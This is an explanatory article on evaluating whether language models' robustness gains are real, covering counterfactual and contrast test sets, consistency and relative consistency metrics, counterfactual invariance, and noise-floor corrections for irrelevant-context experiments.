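# How to measure whether a language model's robustness gains are real

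## What counterfactual test sets are, and what their accuracy mixes together

A counterfactual test set is a collection of test questions altered to find out what a language model's answers depend on. The unaltered questions come from an ordinary test set, called the original set. Each question has a label, which is its right answer, and a model's accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer matches the label. Researchers mostly build counterfactual sets for tasks with a few possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative.

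The extra work is worthwhile because an ordinary test set tends to have the same quirks as the training data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give an example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples in either the training set or the test set. A model can therefore rule out entailment whenever the word "cat" appears and still score well. Collecting more test questions in the same way would not expose this shortcut, because those words would be just as rare in the new entailment examples.

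### One review, edited in two ways

One example from Gardner and colleagues is an IMDb film review. The reviewer grants the director ambition and plenty of gags but complains that the film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". The label is negative. In the edited version, the gags are "hilarious", the film "creates a deep connection with the audience", and the label is positive. The director's name and the opening remark about ambition are unchanged. The two texts form a label-changing pair, which consists of an original and a small edit that changes the correct label. A model that relies only on the director's name will give both texts the same label and get one of them wrong.

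Now suppose someone leaves the complaint alone and adds a sentence saying the reviewer saw the film on a Tuesday. The review is still negative, so the two versions form a label-preserving pair, and a sound model gives both the same answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) call this an invariance test in *Beyond Accuracy*. They ran such tests on tweets about airlines, swapping place names or adding random web links. When they changed only the place name, Google's commercial sentiment service failed in 20.8% of cases and Microsoft's in 7.0%.

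People wrote the first large sets of label-changing reviews by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to revise 2,500 IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers swapped adjectives, and others put scare quotes around praise to suggest sarcasm or changed a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8. The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%. The final test set held 488 reviews. Gardner and colleagues prefer that a dataset's creators write the edits, without consulting any model's answers, because doing so would bias the set towards that model's weaknesses. They also warn that such sets can reveal a model's failures but not confirm its success, because nobody can write and label every variation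 on a question.

Automatic methods are cheaper. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) lists several, including hand-written rules that rearrange a parsed sentence, searches for suitable replacement words, and models that fill in blanked-out words. More recent systems use a large language model for the whole process. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text, a second model classifies the result, and the first model tries again with feedback until the second model's prediction flips or the maximum number of rounds is reached. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates label-preserving edits. One language model rewrites a text to remove a suspect cue, a short program checks that the cue is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning is unchanged.

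### Features to ignore and features not to use alone

The cue is usually a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but should not decide the answer. Kaushik and colleagues found that simple classifiers that weigh individual words had learned to count "romantic" in favour of a film and "horror" against it. When they asked crowd workers to reverse a review's sentiment, the workers left such words in place. One of these classifiers scored 80.0% on the original reviews and 51.0% on the edited ones, about the same as random guessing.

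Some spurious features, unlike "horror", can affect the right answer. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from features whose effect depends on the context. A director's name or a pair of exclamation marks is irrelevant, because changing it leaves the right answer the same. The effect of the word "not" depends on the context. For example, the claim that a difference "will not grow" contradicts the statement that it "compounds to a hefty sum over time", but with the "not" blanked out, a reader couldn't tell whether the two conflict.

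Joshi and colleagues make the distinction exact with two probabilities. For examples that have both the feature and the label, the probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change if the feature changes. For examples that have neither, the probability of sufficiency is how likely the label is to appear if the feature is added. Both are low for an irrelevant feature. "Not" has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, so they call it a necessary feature, though still a spurious one, because it does not determine the label by itself. They concede that on a strict reading almost any feature in language is spurious, because context can always modify its effect.

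A model should ignore features that don't affect the right answer, but it needs the information in a word like "not". It misuses "not" if it predicts "contradiction" or "negative" whenever the word appears, without working out what the word negates. Joshi and colleagues tested the difference between irrelevant and necessary features by removing them from a model's internal representation of a text. Accuracy barely fell when they removed an exclamation-mark cue that they had planted in the data. When they removed lexical overlap, the extent to which the second sentence of a pair repeats words from the first, accuracy dropped sharply because overlap is part of the evidence for entailment.

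The distinction also determines how to build the test. If a feature is irrelevant, the tester only has to alter it and check that the answer stays the same. That check doesn't work for a necessary feature, because altering it should change the answer. The tester has to hold the feature fixed and change the words around it, which introduces new features. Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter. They tested RoBERTa-large on two sets of sentence pairs with high overlap but no entailment. It got 93.6% right on pairs from its usual data, but only 56.2% on HANS, a challenge set that uses passives and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in that data. The model therefore appears to rely heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on the other set.

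### A ten-point gain and its possible causes

Suppose a team retrains a model to make it more robust. Its score on the original set is 90% both before and after, while its score on the counterfactual set rises from 60% to 70%. The model may now rely less on the spurious feature, but there are six other possible explanations for the gain, and several can apply at once.

If a model really relies less on a feature, its accuracy should improve mainly on examples where the feature points to a wrong answer. Ravuru and Srivastava use such examples to screen for reliance. They count how often a model gives the answer that usually goes with a cue when the cue is present and that answer is wrong, and compare this with the rate when the cue is absent. A correlation in the data doesn't show that a model relies on the cue. A BERT model exploited several cues for contradiction that did not affect a RoBERTa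 model trained on the same data. The gain should also exceed any gain on plain rewordings, because every edit changes wording as well as the feature of interest. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of a model's answers changed. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. If a model had only become steadier under any rewording, the gender swaps alone would make it seem to have stopped using gender.

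Better general ability could also explain the gain. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT only on original reviews, increasing the number from 1,700 to 19,000 raised its accuracy on the edited reviews from 82.2% to 88.3%. Accuracy on the original reviews rose by almost as much, from 87.4% to 93.2%, as one would normally expect if general ability were the cause. The team's flat 90% therefore counts against this explanation but doesn't exclude it, since accuracy on the original set may have little room to rise. Gardner and colleagues scored only 94.3% when they tested themselves on IMDb reviews. A general improvement should still show up on other hard questions that don't contain the spurious feature.

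Retraining may also have made the model familiar with the style of the edits, which is recognisable. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* also raises the possibility that the apparent benefits of edited reviews come partly from their distinctive language.

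That 2019 study also tested whether models could tell the two apart. If familiarity causes the gain, the gain should be largest on the kinds of edits the model has seen and should shrink or vanish on others. Joshi and He (2021) report this pattern in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. After training on edits that insert words, a model beat its baseline on insertions but fell well below it on edits that swap words. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) kept all edited examples out of their test sets to avoid inflated scores.

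The altered questions can also be harder or easier than the originals for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature, which is a difficulty shift. When Gardner and colleagues altered DROP, a reading test about numbers in a passage, they added reasoning steps to some questions. Alterations can also make questions easier. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), a language model reversed the sentiment of messages full of local shorthand and mixed languages, often translating them into English or tidying them into standard Swahili. GPT-4-Turbo's score rose from 0.960 to 0.980 on the altered messages, and the tidying may have helped. A fixed set cannot become easier between two tests, so difficulty matters in the team's case only if the team rewrote the set in the meantime, or if retraining taught the model to cope with the added difficulty without changing its reliance on the feature. If two sets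 differ in difficulty, we would expect people to score differently on them too. On Quoref, another reading test, human scores fell from 95.2% to 88.4% after the edits.

A label shift is a difference between the two sets in how often each label is correct. It becomes a problem when retraining moves the model's decision threshold, the amount of evidence it needs before it gives a particular answer. Suppose four fifths of the counterfactual reviews are negative, and the model at first gets 55% of those and 80% of the positive ones right, for 60% overall. After retraining, it predicts "negative" more readily and gets 70% of each right, for 70% overall. On an evenly balanced original set, the extra successes on negative reviews can cancel the extra failures on positive ones and leave the score at 90%. A gain on one label alongside a loss on the other is a sign of this problem. Reversing every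 review in a balanced set avoids the label shift, but editing reviews with only one of the labels creates it. The sexism data that Sen and colleagues used has edited examples only for the label "not sexist", so a model could score higher on a test set made of those edits by calling fewer things sexist.

Some of the labels in the edited set may be wrong. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had people read film reviews that language models had edited to reverse the sentiment, 45 for each combination of model and editing method. The readers judged that only 42% to 73% of the edits had succeeded, depending on the combination. The same paper distinguishes edits that change the true label from edits that change some model's prediction. *iFlip* counts an edit as valid if it changes a model's prediction, so a valid edit can still have the wrong label. If a model is retrained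 on edits from the same source as the test set, its accuracy on the set can rise because it has learned to repeat the labeling errors. That gain should disappear once people check the labels and remove the bad examples.

The remaining explanation is chance, which can come from both the questions and the training. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference between 60% and 70% has a standard error of about 3 points on a set of 488 questions and nearly 7 points on a set of 100. Results also vary between training runs. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), repeated runs of BERT's larger version on one task gave test error rates with a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared 100 training runs of the same model and found similar scores on the standard test but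 large differences in how the models handled other data, so a steady score on the original set is little evidence against chance. Models that sample their answers add more noise. According to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a limited number of samples can make irrelevant context appear to have an effect when it has none. If the ten points are due to chance, they should not recur when the team retrains with different random seeds and tests on new questions.

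### The questions behind the measures

No single measure separates all of these causes. Researchers have proposed several measures, each suited to a different question. In the table, "distribution" means the kind of data the examples come from.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the model get every member of a pair or larger bundle right? | Consistency |
| Is its consistency high for a model of its accuracy? | Relative consistency |
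| Did accuracy rise or fall overall after the alteration? | Net change |
| How far did results on single examples move, in either direction? | Instability |
| Does the model tell the labels apart better, or has its threshold moved? | Measures of discrimination that set the threshold aside |
| How much accuracy does the model lose between the training distribution and a new one? | Source drop |
| How far does it fall short of a model that trained on the new distribution? | Target drop |
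| Is accuracy on the shifted set higher than accuracy on the standard set would lead one to expect? | Effective robustness |
| How accurate is the model on the subgroup where it does worst? | Worst-group accuracy |
| What fraction of its earlier accuracy did the model lose after the alteration? | Performance drop rate |

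## Scoring pairs whose right answer changes

Consistency, the first measure in the table, suits label-changing pairs such as the film review and its edited version. Gardner and colleagues call an original and its edits a contrast set, and they count the set as a success only if the model gets every member right:

consistency = sets with every answer right ÷ all sets

In their film reviews, each set is a single pair. A BERT model classified 93.8% of the original test reviews and 84.2% of the edited reviews correctly, but got both right in only 77.8% of pairs.

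Consistency shows when a model relies on one cue. The model that judges reviews by the director's name alone gets exactly one member of every pair right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. Random guessing would also average 50% accuracy, but it would get both members right in a quarter of pairs.

Gardner and colleagues found a similar problem in a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. The final phrase describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard test but got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. They concluded that the parser chose mainly by the words "demanded talks with", which both sentences share, and almost never changed its choice because of what came next.

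The 25% chance level for random guessing assumes that the guesses within a pair are independent. BERT could often tell edited reviews from original ones, and a model with that ability could call every original positive and every edited review negative. If half the originals are positive, it would get both members right in half of all pairs without using any information about sentiment. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how language models represent choices they have yet to make, ran into this problem because its first test took 25% as the chance level for two correct predictions. In simulated data that contained no information, predictions that were always opposite within a pair were both correct 50% of the time, and the test produced a false discovery every time. The researchers then scored single predictions against 50% instead, which brought false discoveries below 2.5%.

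Consistency figures also depend on the size of the set, so they are not comparable between sets of different sizes. If a model gets each question right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer every question correctly in 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five.

In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that all-or-nothing scoring also underrates models. They studied tests such as Winoground, which gives a model two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The usual score requires four comparisons to come out right, which happens one time in six if the similarity scores are random. They instead give credit if the correct pairing has a higher total similarity than the swapped one, which happens half the time with random scores. GPT-4.1's score rose from 69.75% to 91.38%. However, the new score assumes that each caption belongs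 to exactly one image, and any preference that applies equally to both captions cancels out. For film reviews, the equivalent is asking which of the two is more positive. A model that relies heavily on the director's name could answer that correctly and still mislabel one review in every pair.

### Variants of consistency

Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, leave out the pairs in which the model fails on the original. Their method, RGF, searches for passages that nearly answer a question and then writes the questions that those passages do answer. For example, a question about the captain of Richmond Football Club becomes one about the captain of its reserve team. They ask how often a model gets the new question right, given that it got the original right:

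accuracy on the edit given a correct original = consistency ÷ accuracy on the originals

Training on RGF questions raised this score from 64.7% to 76.2% on pairs that ask the same thing about a different subject, and from 52.9% to 66.1% on pairs that ask something different about the same subject. RGF also produced both test sets, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. The paper's table shows gains of 1.2 to 4.2 points on three test sets from other sources, although its text gives 5 to 7.

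The condition also means that two models may be scored on different pairs. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 originals right and also gets the edited version right for 48 of them, for a score of 80%. A better model gets 90 originals right and the edited version right for 63 of them. It scores only 70%, because the edits to the extra originals are harder.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, measure how far a model's confidence moves. DISCO uses GPT-3 to edit one sentence of a pair so that its relation to the other sentence changes. Write x for the original, x′ for the edit, and l and l′ for the labels that the model predicts for each. If p(l|x) is the probability that the model gives to label l on input x, then

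counterfactual sensitivity = ½ × [p(l′|x′) − p(l′|x) + p(l|x) − p(l|x′)]

When there are only two labels and the prediction changes, this simplifies to the sum of the two confidences minus 1. A model that is 90% sure the original review is negative and 80% sure the edited one is positive has a sensitivity of 0.7. If the prediction stays the same, the sensitivity is zero, even if confidence drops from 95% to 51%.

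This formula doesn't use the right answers, so a model that gets both reviews wrong with the same confidence also scores 0.7. A model that becomes more confident in all its answers will also score higher, even if none of the answers change. Chen and colleagues therefore also report consistency, which they call counterfactual accuracy. The two measures can move in opposite directions. On one of their test sets, a model trained on ordinary sentence pairs had a sensitivity of 51.3 out of 100 and a consistency of 39.3%. Adding human-edited pairs to its training data lowered its sensitivity to 34.6 and raised its consistency to 42.8%.

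*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) defines attentiveness as the share of predictions that change when part of the input is replaced. It tests whether a model uses that part. In the sentence-pair task, the tester keeps the second sentence and swaps the first for a random one from the same dataset. The two sentences are now almost certainly unrelated, so a prediction of entailment or contradiction should change to neutral. The tester leaves out pairs that the model called neutral before the swap. A model that uses only the second sentence never changes its answer and scores zero.

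The results support the earlier point that a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model relies on it. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the question alone reveals a lot about the answer. Yet every model tested changed more than 97% of its answers when the passage was replaced with a random one. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, GPT-3's attentiveness fell from 92.9% with no worked examples in the prompt to 62.0% with nine.

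A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. The same study acknowledges that random sentences rarely share words, so a model can score almost perfectly by predicting neutral whenever the overlap is small. Training T5-large on such random pairings raised its attentiveness on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned to use the first sentence, or only to spot mismatched pairs.

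### Why consistency rises with accuracy

A model's accuracy on the originals (A₀) and on the edits (A₁) limits its consistency, which is the share of pairs where it gets both answers right. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that consistency lies between max(0, A₀ + A₁ − 1) and the smaller of A₀ and A₁, and that every value in that range is possible.

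For the team whose model stayed at 90% on the original set and rose from 60% to 70% on the counterfactual set, consistency was between 50% and 60% before retraining and between 60% and 70% afterwards. It could not have fallen, whatever caused the ten-point gain. If errors on the two members of a pair are independent, consistency is the product of the two accuracies, so it rose from 54% to 63%. Accuracy on the edit given a correct original would then be 60% before and 70% after, the same as the counterfactual accuracies.

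Independence is a good approximation for some current models. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on the film-review pairs of Kaushik and colleagues and on pairs from HateCheck, a collection of hateful and harmless statements. The share of pairs with two right answers was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product of the accuracies on the two sides. For example, DeepSeek Flash got 95.5% of one side of the review pairs right and 92.0% of the other. The product is 87.9%, and the model got both right in 87.7% of pairs.

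Wang and Song conclude that scores for pairs mostly restate accuracy, and they suggest reporting φ as well, the correlation between being right on one member and being right on the other. The two quantities are linked:

consistency = A₀A₁ + φ × √[A₀(1 − A₀) × A₁(1 − A₁)]

A cue that pushes both members towards the same answer makes φ negative on label-changing pairs, because the model tends to get one right and the other wrong. The formula also implies that accurate models can have small gaps even when φ is large. At DeepSeek Flash's accuracies, for example, a φ of 0.5 would raise consistency by less than 3 points. On the review pairs, φ stayed within 0.10 of zero, and this is better evidence of near-independence than the small gaps are.

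### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, ask whether a model's consistency is high compared with other models of the same accuracy. Suppose a model answers *a* of the 2*n* questions in *n* pairs correctly, and gets both questions right in *c* of the pairs.

The number of right answers, a, limits c, the number of fully correct pairs. The model has 2n − a wrong answers, and each can rule out at most one pair, so at least n − (2n − a) = a − n pairs are fully correct, or zero if a is smaller than n. Each fully correct pair needs two right answers, so c can't exceed a/2, rounded down.

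Next they count the ways to reach each value. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things from x. There are C(n, c) ways to choose the fully correct pairs. The other a − 2c right answers must each fall in a different pair, since two in the same pair would complete it. There are C(n − c, a − 2c) ways to choose those pairs, and in each of them either member could be the right one. This gives

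ways to get c pairs = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

There are C(2*n*, *a*) ways to place *a* right answers among 2*n* questions. Dividing the first count by this total gives the probability of *c* if the right answers are placed at random.

Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities from the lowest possible value of c up to the value the model achieved. It is the chance that an equally accurate model with randomly placed right answers would do no better, so high values are good. The paper's abstract describes it as the probability that such a model would do better than the one under test, but the paper's formula and all its results follow the definition given here.

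For example, with three pairs and four right answers, c is either 1 or 2. There are 3 × 1 × 4 = 12 ways to get one full pair and 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 ways to get two, for a total of C(6, 4) = 15. A model with one full pair has a relative consistency of 12/15, or 80%, even though its consistency is the lowest possible. This happens because ties count in the model's favour, which makes a large difference in a very small set.

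Johnson and Marasović's main example has 100 pairs. The second model below has higher accuracy and consistency than the first, but much lower relative consistency.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 200 | 130 | 150 |
| Fully correct pairs out of 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Lowest and highest possible | 30 and 65 | 50 and 75 |
| Pairs expected by chance | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| Relative consistency | 93.0% | 37.1% |

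The row for chance explains the difference. If 130 right answers fall at random among 200 questions, the probability that both members of a given pair are right is 130/200 × 129/199, or 42.1%. The first model got about three more pairs right than this chance rate predicts. For 150 right answers the probability is 56.2%, and the second model got about one pair fewer than predicted. These gaps matter because the standard deviation is only about two pairs. Johnson and Marasović still regard the second model as the better one to use. Their measure is meant for comparing training methods by how much they incline a model to get whole pairs right.

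They also reanalyzed the results of Gardner and colleagues. The parser and a RoBERTa model tested on ROPES, a reading test about causes and effects, had similar consistency (17.3% and 17.6%) but very different relative consistency. The parser's accuracy, averaged over originals and edits, was 55.3%. At that accuracy, it would get both answers right in about 31% of pairs by chance, so its relative consistency is close to zero. The ROPES model's accuracy was only 40.1%, which would give about 16% by chance, and its relative consistency is 97.8%.

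The conclusion about the parser is more secure than the one about the ROPES model. Gardner and colleagues reported accuracy on the full original test but not on the examples they later edited, so Johnson and Marasović had to assume that accuracy was similar on both. If the ROPES model got 51.4% of those examples right before they were edited, rather than 47.7%, its consistency would be exactly what chance predicts. For the parser's consistency to match chance, its accuracy on the unedited examples would have to be about 37%, rather than 64.7%.

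### Unequal difficulty and large test sets

The calculation treats every question as equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue. Suppose a model answers each question independently, with a 90% chance of being right on each question in 50 easy pairs and a 40% chance on each question in 50 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 65%, like the first model in the table. On average, it will get both questions right in 81% of the easy pairs and 16% of the hard ones, or 48 to 49 pairs in total, which gives it a relative consistency above 99%. Because shared difficulty raises the score, a high value means little unless the tester controls for difficulty, while a low value is more informative.

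Johnson and Marasović's own results on CondaQA, a reading test about negation, look like an example of this. Each passage comes with three edited versions, one that rewords the negation, one that changes what it applies to, and one that removes it. For one model, relative consistency was 100% on the rewordings, 17.1% on the changes of scope and 10.1% on the removals, although its accuracy was between 66% and 68% on all three. A reworded passage is about as hard as its original and usually has the same answer, so a model tends to get both right or both wrong. Scoring all four versions together gave 99.9%, which hides the two low scores. They recommend using pairs in most cases.

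Small differences in the results can also change the score a lot. On the changes of scope, a different training objective raised relative consistency from 17.1% to 30.4%, which the paper calls a large improvement. The published percentages correspond to 196 pairs. Both versions of the model completed 84 of them, and the new version had two fewer right answers (260 instead of 262). A second training run could easily produce a difference of that size.

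With many pairs, however, the score ends up near 0 or 100%. As a share of all pairs, the standard deviation is roughly p(1 − p)/√n, where p is accuracy and n is the number of pairs, so the same gap from chance spans more standard deviations as the test grows. If the two models in the table kept their percentages on 1,000 pairs, their relative consistencies would be over 99.9% and about 2%, even though neither model had changed. Like a p-value, relative consistency reflects both the size of an effect and the amount of data.

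A saturated score can hide differences. Johnson and Marasović reanalysed three training methods that Dua and colleagues had compared in 2021 on 844 pairs from ROPES. All three had a relative consistency of 100.0%, from which Johnson and Marasović concluded that the best method had improved accuracy and consistency without a trade-off. With standard training, accuracy was 65.7% and consistency 52.1%, about 9 points above the 43.2% expected by chance. With the best method, accuracy was 76.6% and consistency 64.7%, only 6 points above chance. The tendency to get whole pairs right more often than chance may have weakened slightly, but relative consistency could not show this because it was at its maximum for both methods.

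One alternative is to scale a model's consistency between its lowest and highest possible values, which gives 43% and 20% for the two models in the table. Johnson and Marasović considered this but preferred a probability, since the scaled score doesn't show whether a model is above or below chance. On this scale, chance would be 35% for the first model and 25% for the second. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) also compares consistency with upper and lower bounds, for pairs made of an easy problem and a harder one, and calls the result a relative consistency score. On coding problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 34.8% and Llama 2 70B Chat 81.5%, although GPT-4 Turbo's plain consistency was higher. Despite the shared name, this score is not interchangeable with Johnson and Marasović's probability. For label-changing pairs, the gap between consistency and A₀A₁ is easier to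 interpret than either, provided it is reported with φ and a margin of error.

Recent papers still report plain consistency. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports it beside accuracy for CondaQA and calls it arguably the more important of the two. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) also reports both. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) measures consistency on 350 families of logic questions, each containing a base question and other forms of it, such as its contrapositive or a double negation. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right but was consistent across only 60.3% of families. Letting it reason before answering raised its consistency to 85.4%.

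That gap is too wide to come from occasional errors accumulating across versions. If the model were 98.9% accurate on every version and its errors were independent, it would complete about 95% of families of five. Nearly all the failures must involve the reformulated questions, so measuring accuracy on each kind of reformulation would show which kinds the model gets wrong more directly than the family score does.

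## Measuring the effect of irrelevant context

Label-changing pairs test whether a model's answer changes when it should. Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the opposite requirement, that the prediction should stay the same when only something irrelevant changes. Let X be a text and Z a feature that should not influence the prediction, such as the genre of the film under review. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′,

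f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

The equation has to hold for every text, apart from cases with probability zero. Nobody can check this in full, because only one version of each real review exists and a tester can only approximate the other. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what invariance implies for ordinary, unedited data. The implications depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

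### Two causal directions

When a reviewer rates a film and then explains the rating in writing, the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. In such data, the predictions of a model that is invariant to genre do not depend on genre among reviews with the same rating. Suppose 80% of reviews of romantic comedies are positive, but only 40% of reviews of horror films are. A perfect model will label 80% of the romantic comedy reviews and 40% of the horror reviews positive, so that gap is not evidence that it relies on genre. The tester should check whether the model correctly classifies the same share of positive reviews in both genres, then do the same for negative reviews.

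With votes on whether a product review is helpful, the text instead influences the label, because readers vote after reading it. Suppose the model should ignore the review's sentiment, and that people who buy books write more cheerful reviews than other customers and also vote more generously. An invariant model should then predict "helpful" equally often for cheerful and gloomy reviews. But among reviews that readers found helpful, its predictions can differ. Some cheerful reviews got their votes because they were about books, even though they were badly written, and a model that judges by the writing will miss more of those. A comparison that suits one kind of data can therefore wrongly fail an invariant model on the other.

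The choice of condition also matters in training. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT models with a penalty for breaking one condition or the other. On product reviews where the label causes the text, penalising differences within each label made predictions less sensitive to swapped adjectives, while penalising overall differences made them more sensitive.

A model can meet the right condition and still not be invariant, partly because the conditions concern shares of predictions within a group. A change of genre could flip the prediction for one review from positive to negative and for another from negative to positive without changing the shares. According to *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023), almost all causal models that satisfy independence conditions of this kind lack invariance. To find the flips, a tester has to alter each text and compare the model's predictions before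 and after.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Overall accuracy can hide flips in the same way. *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026) measured the effect of placing 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of ordinary test questions (a token is a word or part of one). The words were random strings of three to eight letters, such as "qzdk" and "grfogdm", so they could hardly contain a hint or a misleading fact. Eight models were tested on 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and on 190 from GPQA (graduate-level science). Each model answered every question 20 times without the context and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different contexts. The models did not reason before answering, or did so as little as their settings allowed.

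Write Δᵢ for the change on question i, which is the model's accuracy on that question with the context minus its accuracy without it. Three measures summarise the changes over N questions:

net change = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) ÷ N

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) ÷ N

worst-tail degradation = average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses

Here is an invented example with five questions.

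| Question | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40% | −60 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | +40 |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| Average | 62% | 62% | 0 |

The net change is zero, but the instability is (60 + 0 + 40 + 0 + 20) ÷ 5 = 24 points. Ten percent of five questions rounds up to one, so the worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

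GPT-4.1's results on MMLU-Pro have the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its net change was 0.0, its instability 4.3 points and its worst-tail degradation 19.7 points. The GPQA results are below, in percentage points except in the first column.

| Model | Accuracy without context | Net change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
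| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Instability is the sum of the average gain and the average loss, and net change is the difference between them, so both averages can be calculated from the two measures. Averaged over all questions, Mistral-Large-3 lost about 7 points and gained about 4. The worst tenth of questions accounts for about 5 of the 7 points lost. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained about 11 points and lost between 2 and 3. Its net rise of 8.5 points doesn't show that, on its worst tenth of questions, it lost about as much as GPT-5.4 did.

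Some flips occurred on very easy questions. When asked for 22 ÷ 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 20 without the context but answered 19 with it. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it answered Z without the context and correctly answered E with it.

### Subtracting the noise floor

When a model samples its answers, its scores vary even if nothing else changes. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of 20 answers under the same conditions will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. This noise has little effect on net change, because random gains and losses tend to cancel. It inflates instability, which counts every difference as positive, and inflates worst-tail degradation even more, because that metric selects the questions where chance lowered the score most.

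The researchers estimated how large instability and worst-tail degradation would be if the context had no effect. They drew two groups of answers at random from those the model had given without context, treated one group as if it had been given with context, and calculated both measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result, which they call the noise floor, from the measured values. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, this lowered instability from 13.9 to 11.3 and worst-tail degradation from 65.3 to 53.2. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it lowered instability from 8.5 to 3.0, so more than half of the apparent instability was sampling noise.

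The results for gpt-oss-120b show that subtracting the floor can remove too much. The model's raw instability was 6.6 points, the floor was 5.3, and the corrected instability was 1.2. Its net change was −2.1 points, and the average size of a set of changes can't be smaller than the size of their average, so the corrected figure is too low. This can happen because noise and real changes don't simply add up. If a question's score really moved by 40 points, noise is about as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, so it adds little to the average. *The Illusion of Robustness* acknowledges that the corrected figures are not unbiased estimates.

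It also reports an alternative measure of worst-tail degradation that uses half of the answers to find the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. Bad luck in the first half therefore doesn't affect the measurement. On GPQA, this method gives 61.7 for Mistral-Large-3 instead of 53.2, and 15.6 for GPT-5.5 instead of 12.2. The split is better for a team that wants to know how much a model loses on its worst questions.

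### Different models change on different questions

Irrelevant context did not tend to affect the same questions in different models, which suggests that the questions were not fragile in themselves. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes across questions averaged 0.00. Noise alone can't explain this, because each model's changes were fairly repeatable. Those measured from one half of a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73 with those from the other half. The researchers calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

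They also asked three other models to flag ambiguous questions, but the flags did not predict on which questions GPT-5.4's performance would change. Its performance tended to change more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without context, but the correlation was modest (0.21) and the direction of the change was unpredictable.

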